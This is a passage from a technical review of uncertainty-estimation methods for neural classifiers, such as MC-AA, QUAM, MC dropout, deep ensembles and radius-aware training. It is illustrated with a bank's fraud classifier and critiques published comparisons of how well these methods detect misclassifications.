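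The definition of epistemic uncertainty is disputed. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) defines it in the usual way, as the part of uncertainty that can be reduced. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects that definition in its title.

The Bayesian score is therefore a less reliable standard than the formula suggests, though MC-AA is still not equivalent to Bayesian inference. A bank that needs to know whether more data would help could test this directly by training a classifier on increasingly large samples and checking whether its errors fall.

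### Searching for a network that disagrees

MC-AA looks for the input change that is most likely to change a prediction. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to the weights. Its method, QUAM, keeps the input fixed and looks for another network that fits the training data about as well but gives a different answer. If such a network exists, the original prediction is less certain. The paper calls this network an adversarial model, to distinguish it from an adversarial example, which is a changed input.

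For a payment $x$ and a network with weights $w$, the search looks for a weight change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(p(y \mid x, w),\; p(y \mid x, w+\delta)\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \log p(w \mid D_{\text{train}}) - \log p(w+\delta \mid D_{\text{train}}) \le \gamma$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two predictions are and $\gamma$ limits how much less probable the new network may be, given the training data $D_{\text{train}}$. FGSM limits the size of the change, whereas QUAM limits the damage it does to the fit. This constraint brings back the training data that MC-AA leaves out.

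QUAM starts from the trained network and takes gradient steps that push the prediction for $x$ towards a chosen class, with a growing penalty if the training loss rises too far. It runs one search per class because undirected searches tended to find the same alternative. It averages the disagreement over all the networks visited during these searches, giving more weight to those that fit the data better.

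This search gives sensible results in the harder cases. Deep inside a well-sampled class, changing the network's label for one payment usually changes its neighbours' labels too, which raises the training loss. For the overlapping supermarket payments, moving the fraud probability away from 0.5 also worsens the fit. For the new wallet app, the weights can change without affecting the predictions on any training example, so the search finds a network that gives a different prediction.

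Schweighofer and colleagues tested QUAM on two interlocking crescents of points, where its estimates came closest to the reference, a slow but very accurate sampling method. Its advantage was clearest away from the decision boundary, where deep ensembles, MC dropout and the other methods underestimated the uncertainty. The researchers explain that ordinary training tends to find networks that rely on the same features, so training from a few random starts can miss plausible alternatives.

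On ImageNet, QUAM searched only over the weights of the last layer. Its AUROC for detecting the network's mistakes was 0.904, compared with 0.867 for the entropy of the network's own softmax output, 0.796 for MC dropout and 0.780 for an ensemble of networks of different sizes. Dropout and the ensemble may still help catch errors, because the test used only the epistemic part of their uncertainty and most mistakes may well come from ambiguous images. The comparison also limited dropout to the last layer.

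QUAM's main drawback is that it must run new searches for every input and needs the training data to do so, whereas MC-AA needs only the trained network and a couple of dozen passes. Schweighofer and colleagues argue that the extra computation is worthwhile when a single decision carries high stakes. They also found that, with equal computation, QUAM beat MC dropout on unfamiliar images when it searched only the most probable classes.

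The formula above uses the full posterior, which becomes stricter as examples accumulate, but the published algorithm compares average training losses. Copying each of 100 payments a thousand times would leave the average unchanged, so the search would not change either. This matters for the two banks with identical weights, because a user who wants QUAM to distinguish 100 examples from 100,000 has to tighten $\gamma$ as the dataset grows.

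## Head-to-head results against Bayesian and ensemble methods

Alarab and Prakoonwit compared how well MC-AA and the weight-based methods catch a classifier's real mistakes, using data on blockchain fraud in 2021 and on citations and handwritten digits in 2022. MC-AA had the highest headline AUROC on all four datasets, although on the citation data it did so only on an easier version of the task. The results are promising, but the way the two studies tested the rival methods leaves a lot of room for doubt.

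### Fraud on two blockchains

The Bitcoin data in Alarab and Prakoonwit's first study contain 4,545 transactions labelled illicit, such as scams, and 42,019 labelled licit, in 49 batches, one per time step. The study used the first 34 batches for training, reserving the last five of those for choosing settings, and tested on the other 15. Splitting by time is more realistic than splitting at random, because a bank also has to learn from past payments and classify future ones.

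All four methods started from the same design, with two hidden layers of 100 and 81 units. MC-AA perturbed the inputs of an ordinary network with this design, with $\varepsilon_{\max}$ set to 0.1. MC dropout used a dropout rate of 0.3 after each hidden layer and ran every transaction through the network 50 times. DUQ and DUE, the two single-pass methods, used the hidden layers to extract features and added their own output layers.

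MC-AA reached an AUROC of 0.80 for detecting mistakes, and none of the others exceeded 0.75.

The Ethereum data cover 9,841 accounts, of which 22% are fraudulent. Alarab and Prakoonwit reduced the 49 recorded features to 28, split the accounts at random and used a smaller network, with layers of 50 and 25 units. With $\varepsilon_{\max}$ at 0.00081, MC-AA reached an AUROC of 0.88, again the highest of the four methods.

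Alarab and Prakoonwit also plotted the accuracy of the uncertainty labels on the Bitcoin data, which is the share of predictions that are either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. MC-AA's curve was lower than those of the other methods because it marked more correct predictions as uncertain. But it also marked more of the wrong predictions as uncertain, and a larger share of the predictions it marked as certain were correct.

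The lower accuracy isn't very damaging in itself. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions and gets 50 wrong. A method that flags no predictions as mistakes has an accuracy of 95%. A method that flags 100 predictions, including all 50 mistakes, also has an accuracy of 95%, because it raises 50 false alarms. The bank would prefer the second method because it catches every mistake.

But the favourable curves aren't strong evidence either. They depend on a threshold applied to each method's scores, which are rescaled so that the lowest in the test set is 0 and the highest is 1. Taking the square root of every rescaled dropout score would turn 0.25 into 0.5, for example, but keep the predictions in the same order. More predictions would then lie above any given threshold, so dropout would catch more mistakes and raise more false alarms, but it would be no better at distinguishing mistakes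 from correct predictions. A method whose scores sit higher on its own scale will tend to produce the same pattern as MC-AA. The AUROC is a better basis for comparison because it depends only on the order of the predictions.

### Citations and handwritten digits

The second study, Alarab and Prakoonwit's multi-class paper, added deep ensembles to the comparison and dropped DUE. It used ten passes for MC dropout, ten copies for MC-AA and ten networks for the ensemble, which is more even than comparing 20 copies with 50 passes.

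On Cora, the set of academic papers in seven subjects, Alarab and Prakoonwit trained six kinds of graph network on 140 papers and tested them on 1,000. They describe MC-AA as competitive on most of the networks, based on the ROC and accuracy curves. The exception was LEConv, where the perturbed copies often stayed in their predicted class. After they retrained LEConv only to distinguish class 4 from the other classes, MC-AA reached an AUROC of 0.889 and did better than the other methods.

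The 0.889 comes from a different task, with a new network that made different mistakes, so it doesn't show how much the conversion improved MC-AA on the original seven classes. Alarab and Prakoonwit tried the conversion only on LEConv, where MC-AA had failed, and for only one of the seven classes. It is also unclear how many other methods MC-AA beat there, because the text lists all four methods but the caption of the results plot names only MC-AA and MC dropout.

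The Cora results also illustrate the threshold problem. DUQ caught the largest share of mistakes on all six graph networks, but its accuracy was poor, and Alarab and Prakoonwit judged its overall performance deficient. On Bitcoin, MC-AA had caught more mistakes but had lower accuracy, and they had called that trade-off favourable. DUQ's accuracy may well have been much worse than MC-AA's, but catching more mistakes at a given threshold has to count the same way for both methods.

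For the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, the classifier was a convolutional network with an accuracy of over 98%. (The paper gives 90,000 training images, although the standard set has 60,000.) MC-AA reached an AUROC of 0.98, the highest of the four methods, without any conversion to two classes. The network made at most 200 mistakes on the 10,000 test images. An AUROC of 0.98 means that, on average, 2% of the correct predictions, or about 196 images, had higher uncertainty scores than a given mistake. A person checking the most uncertain digits first would therefore still see many correct ones.

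Alarab and Prakoonwit also report the average uncertainty for correct and for wrong predictions on the digits. The last column, which is not in their paper, is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores (the root mean square of the two standard deviations).

| Method | Mean score, correct (standard deviation) | Mean score, wrong (standard deviation) | Difference divided by spread |
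|---|---|---|---|
| MC-AA | 0.099 (0.177) | 0.765 (0.144) | 4.1 |
| MC dropout | 0.016 (0.069) | 0.456 (0.220) | 2.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.012 (0.058) | 0.398 (0.218) | 2.4 |
| DUQ | 0.073 (0.085) | 0.272 (0.175) | 1.4 |

MC-AA's scores for mistakes are nearly twice the ensemble's, but this doesn't necessarily mean it is nearly twice as uncertain about them. These scores have been through the same rescaling, so a single odd image can change every number in a row. Suppose a method's lowest score is zero and it gives most mistakes about 0.4 nats. If its highest score is 0.5 nats, those mistakes score 0.8 after rescaling. If one odd image raises the highest score to 1.0 nats, they score 0.4.

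The last column avoids this, because the rescaling changes the difference and the spread by the same factor. MC-AA still leads clearly, so the scaling alone doesn't explain its advantage. However, the measure in this column works best for bell-shaped distributions, and these are very lopsided. MC-AA's scores for correct predictions can't be below zero, but their standard deviation is larger than their mean. Most of them must therefore be close to zero, with a long tail of higher scores that are the false alarms.

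### Different classifiers make different mistakes

The methods in the blockchain study had different sets of mistakes to detect, which makes their AUROCs harder to compare. DUQ and DUE have different output layers and training objectives from the MC-AA network, so they label some transactions differently. Even the MC dropout network was trained differently, since it used dropout in training and the MC-AA network apparently didn't.

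This matters because a classifier can raise its AUROC by getting more predictions wrong. In the earlier example with ten payments, the classifier was wrong at confidences of 0.93 and 0.54 and had an AUROC of 0.75. Suppose a worse classifier gives the same ten confidences but is also wrong about the payment at 0.66. Its seven correct and three wrong predictions make 21 pairs. The mistakes at 0.54 and 0.66 have lower confidence than all seven correct predictions, and the one at 0.93 has lower confidence than four of them, so 18 of the 21 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC rises to 0.86. The bank is worse off because the classifier makes one more mistake, even though that mistake is easy to spot.

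Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, deal with a related problem in a benchmark of fourteen methods. Because many methods change the predictions as well as the uncertainty, they normalise the area under the risk–coverage curve:

$$\text{normalised AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{best}}}{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}_{\text{best}}}$$

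Here "best" is the lowest area that any ordering of the same predictions could give, and "random" is the area for a random ordering. The result is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one, whatever the classifier's accuracy.

Normalising the AURC helps, but it doesn't correct for differences in how hard the mistakes are to rank. In the example above, the extra mistake worsens the plain AURC from 0.095 to 0.116 but improves the normalised version from 0.38 to 0.22, because the new mistake is easy to rank. The cleanest test would compute the scores on one trained network where possible, as it is for MC-AA, MC dropout and softmax confidence. For methods that need their own network, it would report the error rate after rejection.

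Alarab and Prakoonwit report that all the methods reached the same accuracy in the digits experiment, so large differences in the number of mistakes can't explain MC-AA's lead. Differences in which digits the methods got wrong could still explain some of it, but probably not much.

### Mutual information may have handicapped the rivals

Both studies scored MC dropout, DUE and the deep ensemble with mutual information, the same formula MC-AA uses. The comparison may still be unfair, because for weight-based methods mutual information is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty, so it may miss mistakes the classifier makes where the classes overlap.

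Paplhám and colleagues worked out which score is best for which purpose. Let $A(x)$ be the error that even the best possible predictor would make on input $x$, and let $E(x)$ be the regret, meaning the extra error the actual classifier makes because it doesn't know the true probabilities. Suppose a user wants to keep as many predictions as possible while limiting the average error and the average regret among them. They proved that the best rule keeps an input if

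$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,E(x) \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold and $\lambda$ lies between ½ and 1. If only the error matters, $\lambda$ is ½, and the two parts count equally. If only the regret matters, $\lambda$ is 1, and the aleatoric part drops out. Misclassification detection is about the error, so it calls for total uncertainty.

For example, well-trained networks agree that the thief's supermarket payment has a 0.5 probability of being fraud, so an ensemble's mutual information ranks it among the safest predictions. MC-AA flags the payment as uncertain, and the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction would too.

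A test that scores every method by mutual information therefore favours MC-AA wherever mistakes come mainly from overlapping classes, the case its inventors care about most. It is unclear how large this effect was, because real ensembles rarely agree exactly and their mutual information partly tracks total uncertainty. But the effect can be large, and may have been in the ImageNet test of QUAM, where the epistemic scores of MC dropout and an ensemble did clearly worse than the softmax entropy of a single network.

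The results on the digits also hint that the ensemble was not tested at its best. Ensembles usually separate mistakes from correct predictions better than MC dropout does, but here the ensemble did slightly worse, as measured by the difference divided by the spread.

### Missing baselines, tuning and repeated runs

Neither study reports softmax confidence as a baseline. This is the biggest gap, because softmax confidence and the adversarial score give the same ranking in a linear two-class model with a fine grid, so a study has to show that they differ usefully in a deep one. The baseline would have been easy to include, since one of MC-AA's copies has a step of zero and therefore gives the ordinary softmax output. Without it, we can't tell whether the AUROC of 0.80 on Bitcoin comes from the perturbations or from a network whose confidence was already informative.

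The methods compared on the blockchain data were also fairly weak. Alarab and Prakoonwit themselves describe DUQ as good at finding unfamiliar data but unreliable for noisy data, so its poor results on ordinary mistakes are unsurprising. Only the second study includes deep ensembles, the strongest of the common methods in most comparisons.

Tuning may have helped MC-AA as well. In the blockchain study, Alarab and Prakoonwit tuned $\varepsilon_{\max}$ for the same measure they then used to compare the methods, but they say only that they chose the dropout rate of 0.3 "empirically". A poor rate can make dropout perform much worse. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used a rate of 0.1 when they compared dropout with deep ensembles, and found that 0.5 did worse. The Cora and digits experiments used 0.5. The digit network also had just one dropout layer, near its output, so the ten passes differed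 only there.

Neither study reports results from repeated training runs. The Ethereum test set has about 1,968 accounts. If the network labelled 95% of them correctly, there were about 98 mistakes to detect, and an AUROC of 0.88 would have a standard error of about 0.02 from the choice of test accounts alone. Retraining the network from a different random start would add more variation, which can be large. Saran and colleagues trained every network in their genomics comparison five times. On one protein-binding task, their Bayesian network had an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.95 in four runs and 0.65 in the fifth, so a study with a single run could have reported either result.

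MC-AA's lead may still be real, since it came first on four quite different datasets, and by a wide margin on the digits. Replications by other researchers would be more informative than further arguments about the design, but a brief search found none. The 2023 follow-up on graph networks is by the same authors. The search also found no later test of an adversarial input score against full deep ensembles, although such tests weren't its main target. One later comparison covers only ensembles of last layers, which share the rest of the network.

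### What each method costs

MC-AA takes less work to set up, because a bank with a fraud classifier already in service only has to choose $\varepsilon_{\max}$. A deep ensemble of five requires at least four more training runs, and its storage grows in proportion to the number of members (Klein, 2025, *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*).

Once the networks are in use, the order reverses. MC-AA needs one backward pass and about 20 forward passes for each payment, while an ensemble of five needs five forward passes. The network for the Ethereum accounts gives a feel for the balance:

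- Assume that a backward pass costs twice as much as a forward pass. MC-AA with 21 copies then costs the equivalent of 23 forward passes per account and the ensemble costs 5, a difference of 18.
- Training means a forward and a backward pass for each of about 6,900 accounts, repeated 50 times, which is equivalent to about 1.03 million forward passes. Four extra networks cost about 4.1 million.
- Dividing 4.1 million by 18 gives about 230,000.

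After about 230,000 predictions, the ensemble has used less computation in total than MC-AA. A large bank could process that many payments in a morning. The break-even point is higher with a larger training set or fewer copies. With ten copies and ten networks, as in the 2022 study, the two methods need about the same computation per prediction, and MC-AA still needs less for training.

The claim that MC-AA takes less computation than MC dropout has weaker support. Alarab and Prakoonwit call their choice of 50 dropout passes arbitrary, and they don't report how well dropout does with 10 or 20. In their money-laundering experiments, MC-AA was no faster than dropout.

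Ensembles have also become faster to run. Klein tested a design in which ten output layers share the rest of one network, with a training term that pushes their predictions apart on extra unlabelled inputs. On a small ARM processor, a batch of 128 digit images took 2.6 milliseconds with a single network, 25.5 with ten separate networks and 3.0 with the shared design. Klein reports that, in a broader set of experiments, the shared design's uncertainty estimates were as good as or better than those of full ensembles, though it was more sensitive to its settings. MC-AA would take about twice as long as the ten separate networks and would need software that can compute gradients on the device.

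### How the Bayesian and ensemble methods rank

MC dropout usually does worse than deep ensembles, so a method that beats it may not beat them. In 2016, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave dropout as many passes as the ensemble had networks, and the ensemble still did better on all three of their measures. Their method also used FGSM, but only in training, to add perturbed copies of the inputs. This helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as they added networks.

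Recent comparisons on images mostly agree. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) trained the same network design on CIFAR-10 with each method and ranked deep ensembles first for accuracy, calibration and telling familiar from unfamiliar images. MC dropout did worse than the ensembles but better than a single network. On the most heavily corrupted images, the ensemble was no more accurate than dropout (57.5% against 57.8%), but its probabilities matched the results better.

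Klein compared methods on a toy regression problem where a network predicts a noisy sine wave. This isn't classification, but the true amount of noise is known. MC dropout did worst. With nearly every setting, its uncertainty estimates failed to increase outside the range of the training data. Ensembles were reliable, and their estimates settled with about ten members. Gillis and Trappenberg's survey similarly notes that dropout's sub-networks are strongly correlated and that the method tends to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

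Bayesian networks can outrank ensembles, though they take more work. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method, approximates the posterior accurately, and Gillis and Trappenberg treat it as the reference for the other methods, but it is too slow for most large networks. Variational inference needs less computation but is less accurate. Even so, the variational Bayesian network responded most consistently in the genomics comparison by Saran and colleagues, where the ensemble had ten members and the other two methods used 100 passes.

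That comparison is better controlled than most, because Saran and colleagues trained the models to similar accuracy. When they made one class of cells rare in the training data, the Bayesian network became much more uncertain about that class, the ensemble slightly more and MC dropout not at all. When they enriched two of the three classes in a protein-binding task, the ensemble became more confident about all three, including the third, which was now relatively rare. MC dropout did best, however, at separating virus sequences from the human sequences used in training, with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the Bayesian network and 0.84 for the ensemble.

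On the protein-binding data, any two methods also shared an average of 69 to 88 of their 100 most uncertain sequences per class. With that much overlap, a gap in AUROC comes from a fairly small set of inputs and may not hold on another dataset.

Paplhám and colleagues found similar reversals among the fourteen methods. They used photographs that many people had labelled, and took the spread of the human answers as a proxy for the true probabilities. They then ranked the methods by how well their epistemic scores identified regret, detected unfamiliar images and chose examples for labelling. Some methods ranked near the top on one task and near the bottom on another. The rankings for each task stayed stable when they repeated the training, so chance doesn't explain the reversals.

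A bank that wants to catch a classifier's mistakes should therefore look for studies that compare how well the methods do this, using total uncertainty for the weight-based methods and testing all scores on similar classifiers. Neither of the two studies includes a deep ensemble scored by the entropy of its averaged prediction, which would be the natural comparison for MC-AA.

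## What input perturbation adds to softmax confidence

A bank that runs a fraud classifier already gets a softmax confidence for every payment. Perturbing the payments takes extra computation, and is useful only if the classifier's response still separates right predictions from wrong ones among payments with the same clean output (the logits before any change to the input).

Suppose a bank's fraud classifier gives 100 payments the same logits, 2.0 for legitimate and 0.5 for fraudulent, and 18 of the predicted labels are wrong. Softmax confidence is 0.82 for all 100, so an analyst can't use it to pick out the 18 errors. Input perturbation adds information if those 18 labels tend to change after smaller changes to the input than the other 82. If all 100 respond alike, it adds nothing for these payments, however well it detects errors across all the bank's payments.

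The robust radius is roughly the margin divided by the slope, so it adds information to softmax confidence only if the network's output is steeper around its mistakes than around correct predictions with the same margin.

An AUROC above 0.5 is not enough to show that input perturbation adds information to softmax confidence, because the perturbation score may only duplicate information in the margin. A higher AUROC than that of softmax confidence is better evidence, but not proof, because with three or more classes another summary of the same logits might also outperform softmax confidence.

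### Adversarial sensitivity and calibration

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave an early reason to expect that input perturbation adds information to softmax confidence. They used a strong attack to estimate each test image's Euclidean distance to the decision boundary, sorted the images into ten equal groups by distance, and compared average confidence with accuracy in each group. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet, confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. The gap was generally widest for the images that were easiest to attack, except in the most easily attacked tenth on ImageNet, where confidence matched accuracy fairly well.

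This does not hold the clean output fixed. Suppose a network is right on 60% of predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 and on 99% of those made with a confidence of 0.99, regardless of distance from the boundary. Images near the boundary mostly have the lower confidence, so their confidence would exceed their accuracy by about 20 percentage points, while distant images would show almost no gap. But for predictions with the same confidence, distance would not help predict which were correct.

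Qin and colleagues also trained each network five times and found that the predicted probabilities of easily attacked images varied most between runs. Deep ensembles measure this kind of variation, so the radius in a single network partly predicts how much several networks would disagree. The single network's confidence might predict this disagreement just as well.

Qin and colleagues then used the distances to adjust label smoothing during training. Label smoothing replaces the usual training label, which gives the correct class a probability of 1, with a softer one, such as 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of nine others. Their method, AR-AdaLS, sorts the training images into ten groups by distance and softens each group's labels separately. After every pass through the data, it compares the network's confidence with its accuracy on the matching group of validation images, and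 softens the group's labels further if the network is overconfident.

The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points. This is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of predictions with similar confidence. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one constant chosen on validation data. Mixup trains the classifier on blends of two images and their labels.

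| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49 | 6.11 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 1.23 | 2.65 |
| AR-AdaLS, ten groups by distance | 0.64 | 2.27 |
| Mixup | 0.78 | 1.69 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.90 | 2.21 |

The methods with one group and ten groups differ only in their use of distance, so comparing them isolates its effect. Distance evidently helps a lot on CIFAR-10 and a little on CIFAR-100. Qin and colleagues grouped the training images by distance rather than confidence, because a trained network is close to 100% confident about nearly all of them. Distance is therefore useful in training partly because confidence is useless there. The bank does not have this problem when it scores a new payment.

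Later studies tested whole models rather than single inputs, and their findings conflict. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) compared more than 70 adversarially trained networks with conventionally trained counterparts and found the adversarially trained ones less overconfident. *Beyond Accuracy*, which covers 326 ImageNet models, found a trend towards higher calibration error with adversarial training. Neither result shows whether a network's confidence is misleading on the inputs that are easiest to attack.

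### The radius and the training behind it

Yan and Weng compared the radius with softmax confidence directly. Their main results combine the radius with Radius Aware Training (RAT), a method that changes how the network learns, so to see what the radius itself adds, we need both scores on the same trained network. The table gives the AUROC for misclassification detection, with the radius estimated by their binary search. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

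| Dataset and network | Softmax, standard training | Radius, standard training | Softmax, RAT | Radius, RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 0.898 | 0.926 | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.924 | – | 0.941 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 0.867 | – | 0.894 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.846 | – | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.864 | – | 0.868 | 0.847 |

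In the first row, replacing softmax confidence with the radius raises the AUROC by 0.028 on the standard network and by 0.021 on the RAT network. Changing the training while keeping softmax confidence raises it by 0.039. Changing the training thus helps more than changing the score, and a bank could get that gain without perturbing payments at prediction time.

Even the 0.028 may overstate what the perturbation adds. ODIN, a score in the main comparison, differs from the softmax baseline only in dividing the logits by a tuned temperature. It reached 0.913 on the standard network, so rescaling the same logits recovers about half of the radius's lead. ODIN had a better (lower) AURC than the radius, at 0.00348 against 0.00408. The radius figures come from a separate ablation, though it probably used the same network.

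On CIFAR-10 with the RAT network, all five methods of estimating the radius had higher AUROCs (0.957 to 0.965) than softmax confidence (0.937). The best was the binary search with PGD in place of FGSM.

The lead disappears as the number of classes grows. On CIFAR-100 the radius matches softmax confidence on one RAT network and does slightly worse on the other, and on ImageNet it does worse by 0.021. Yan and Weng claim that their method beats every other confidence score on every dataset and network. For AUROC, this is true only if "their method" can mean softmax confidence on a RAT network, because on ImageNet the radius does worse than softmax confidence on an ordinary network. To catch 95% of the mistakes on ImageNet, a user would have to reject 53% of the correct predictions with RAT and the radius, 47% with RAT and softmax confidence, and 46% with ordinary training and softmax confidence.

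Yan and Weng do not explain the ImageNet result. One possible cause is that the FGSM direction averages over rival classes, which made it miss the nearest boundary in the earlier example with two kinds of fraud. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so FGSM averages over many more rivals there. DeepFool avoids this averaging, so running it on ImageNet would test the explanation, but Yan and Weng compared the estimators only on CIFAR-10.

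The radius seems to help with confident mistakes. On both CIFAR-100 networks, its AURC is slightly better than softmax confidence's, although its AUROC is no better. The radius and softmax confidence rank the same predictions, so accuracy can't explain the difference. A mistake near the top of the ranking worsens AURC more than one further down, because it raises the error rate at every later point on the curve.

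In another experiment that supports this, Yan and Weng kept only the images whose softmax confidence exceeded a threshold and then raised the threshold. The AUROC of every score fell, but that of the radius fell least. This is as close as they come to holding the clean output fixed, but confidences above a threshold still differ, so the evidence is suggestive rather than direct.

### Why ordinary adversarial training may not help

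RAT grew out of a failure of ordinary adversarial training, which replaces or supplements each training image with a copy that an attack has altered to raise the loss. The network labels the copy correctly only if its margin on the original image is larger than the amount by which the attack reduces it. Training can achieve this by raising the margin or flattening the slope, and either change enlarges the radius.

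Adversarial training also flattens the output around test images that the network will get wrong, because the same weights process every input. In one experiment with a ResNet-18, it multiplied the median radius by 3.7 for correct predictions and by 2.9 for wrong ones. The AUROC of the radius stayed about the same, at 0.825 compared with 0.829. AUROC depends only on how the radii rank, so multiplying them all by the same factor wouldn't change it.

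Yan and Weng therefore wanted to enlarge the radius for correct predictions and shrink it for wrong ones. For a training image that the network labels correctly, RAT adds the loss on the worst copy within a small step, as ordinary adversarial training does. For an image that the network gets wrong, it adds the loss on the easiest copy within the same step:

$$L_{\text{RAT}}(x, y) = \begin{cases} \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x', y) & \text{if } \hat{y}(x) = y \\[4pt] \min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x', y) & \text{if } \hat{y}(x) \neq y \end{cases}$$

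If a step of size $\varepsilon$ towards the true class is enough to correct a mistake, the loss in the second case is low and does little to change the network. RAT therefore adds only a small penalty for mistakes close to the boundary. The full objective is the sum of this term and the ordinary loss. Both cases use a single FGSM step with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, which is larger than the median radius of either group in the ResNet-18 experiment.

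A second ablation, with WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10, contradicts the first. Every row uses the radius as the score, and "reversed" training uses the easiest copy for all images.

| Training | AUROC (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.926 (0.005) |
| Adversarial | 0.955 (0.007) |
| Reversed | 0.950 (0.008) |
| RAT | 0.959 (0.003) |

Ordinary adversarial training provides almost 90% of the improvement here, and the difference between it and RAT is well within the variation between repetitions. Reversed training, which should shrink all the radii, helps nearly as much. In the ResNet-18 experiment, neither helped. Yan and Weng cite the first ablation as the reason for designing RAT and the second as evidence that it works, but do not discuss the conflict between them.

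RAT may behave much like adversarial training because a large network soon labels nearly all its training images correctly, so the rule for misclassified images would rarely apply. It is harder to explain why two opposite objectives help almost equally, unless the improvement comes from something they share, possibly mixup. Yan and Weng used mixup in all their RAT training. If the adversarial and reversed networks were also trained with it but the standard one wasn't, mixup could account for much of the difference.

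Mixup alone reached 0.934 on this network, close to the 0.937 for RAT with softmax confidence. Mixup can't be the whole explanation, because on ResNet-110 it reached only 0.899 by itself, below ordinary training at 0.924, while RAT with softmax confidence reached 0.941. Training the networks with mixup and with RAT separately would show what each contributes.

### A label flip requires a small margin or a large displacement

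Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, address the question with a proof and a large set of experiments. Their proof begins with what has to happen for a label to change. Let $z$ be the clean logits, $z'$ the logits after a change to the input, and $\Delta = z' - z$ the displacement. If the label flips, some class $j$ has caught up with the originally predicted class $\hat{y}$:

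$$z_j + \Delta_j \ge z_{\hat{y}} + \Delta_{\hat{y}}$$

Rearranging gives

$$z_{\hat{y}} - z_j \le \Delta_j - \Delta_{\hat{y}}$$

The left side is at least the logit margin $m(x)$, because no class scores higher than the runner-up except the predicted one. The right side is at most $|\Delta_j| + |\Delta_{\hat{y}}|$. For any two numbers, $(a+b)^2 \le 2(a^2+b^2)$, since the difference between the two sides is $(a-b)^2$. The squares of these two entries add up to no more than the squared length of the whole displacement, so

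$$m(x) \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

The payment with logits of 2.0 and 0.5 has a margin of 1.5, so flipping its label requires a logit displacement of length at least $1.5/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.06$. Lowering the larger logit by 0.75 and raising the smaller by 0.75 gives a displacement of this length and produces a tie. A longer displacement does not always flip the label. For example, raising both logits by 5 gives a displacement of length about 7.1 but leaves the label the same.

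Whether the label flips therefore depends on the clean margin and on how the logits move. The bank already includes the margin, so the perturbation can add information only through the movement of the logits. Kalita and Singh use this to state when the perturbation is redundant. If, among inputs with the same clean logits, this movement has the same distribution for right and wrong predictions, then observing label flips or changes in confidence cannot improve on the best score that uses the clean logits alone.

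The same reasoning applies to adversarial changes, because MC-AA's score also depends only on the clean logits and their displacements. In a linear two-class model, if two payments have the same clean output, FGSM moves their logits identically, so the redundancy condition holds exactly. This agrees with the earlier result that MC-AA and softmax confidence rank payments in the same order. Whether the condition holds in a deep network can only be determined from data.

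### Certifying a label without perturbing the input

Kalita and Singh also use the inequality to predict that a label will survive a fixed set of changes, without applying them to the input in question. The bank would proceed as follows:

1. Take 1,000 recent payments, which need no labels. Apply every change in the set to each one and record $\sqrt{2}$ times its largest displacement.
2. Sort the 1,000 values and take the 951st smallest as the threshold.
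3. Run a new payment through the network once, unchanged, and certify its label if the margin exceeds the threshold.

If a certified payment's label would flip, the inequality implies that $\sqrt{2}$ times the payment's largest displacement exceeds the threshold. When the new payment comes from the same source as the 1,000, this value is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most 50/1,001, just under 5%. The probability that the bank certifies a payment whose label would flip is therefore also below 5%. The same argument works for limits other than 5%.

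Every limit held in all 84 runs. At the 5% setting, the rule certified 23.2% of images on average, and only 0.02% of all images were certified but flipped. The network was right on 98.9% of certified images and 82.6% of the others. Selecting predictions with large margins would produce this gap in accuracy anyway, so the gap doesn't show that the displacements help to detect mistakes.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the 5% limit applies to the share of all images that are certified and then change label, not to the share of certified images that do. With 23.2% of images certified, more than a fifth of the certified labels could change within the limit. For the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the rule certified only 1.2% of images, so the limit would have held even if all of their labels had changed. In practice, about one certified image in a thousand changed label. The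 certificate also doesn't show that a label is correct, since a wrong label can be stable too.

### Results for six mild changes

In their experiments, Kalita and Singh made six altered copies of each image: one rotated by two degrees, one with 10% more brightness, one with 10% more contrast, one with faint noise, one slightly blurred and one compressed as a JPEG. None of these changes is adversarial. Label stability is the share of the six altered images that keep the original label. The consistency score averages label stability with one minus the mean change in the network's top confidence. If five of the six images keep their label and the confidence changes by 0.10 on average, the score is $(0.83 + 0.90)/2 \approx 0.87$.

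The results come from 201 evaluations on three sets of ordinary photographs and one of retinal scans. Some networks were "frozen", so only a new output layer was trained on top of features learned from ImageNet. The table gives the mean AUROC for detecting mistakes on clean images. For the ensembles, the softmax column uses the average prediction of five output layers on shared features.

| Networks (number of runs) | Softmax confidence | Consistency score | Label stability |
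|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks (48) | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
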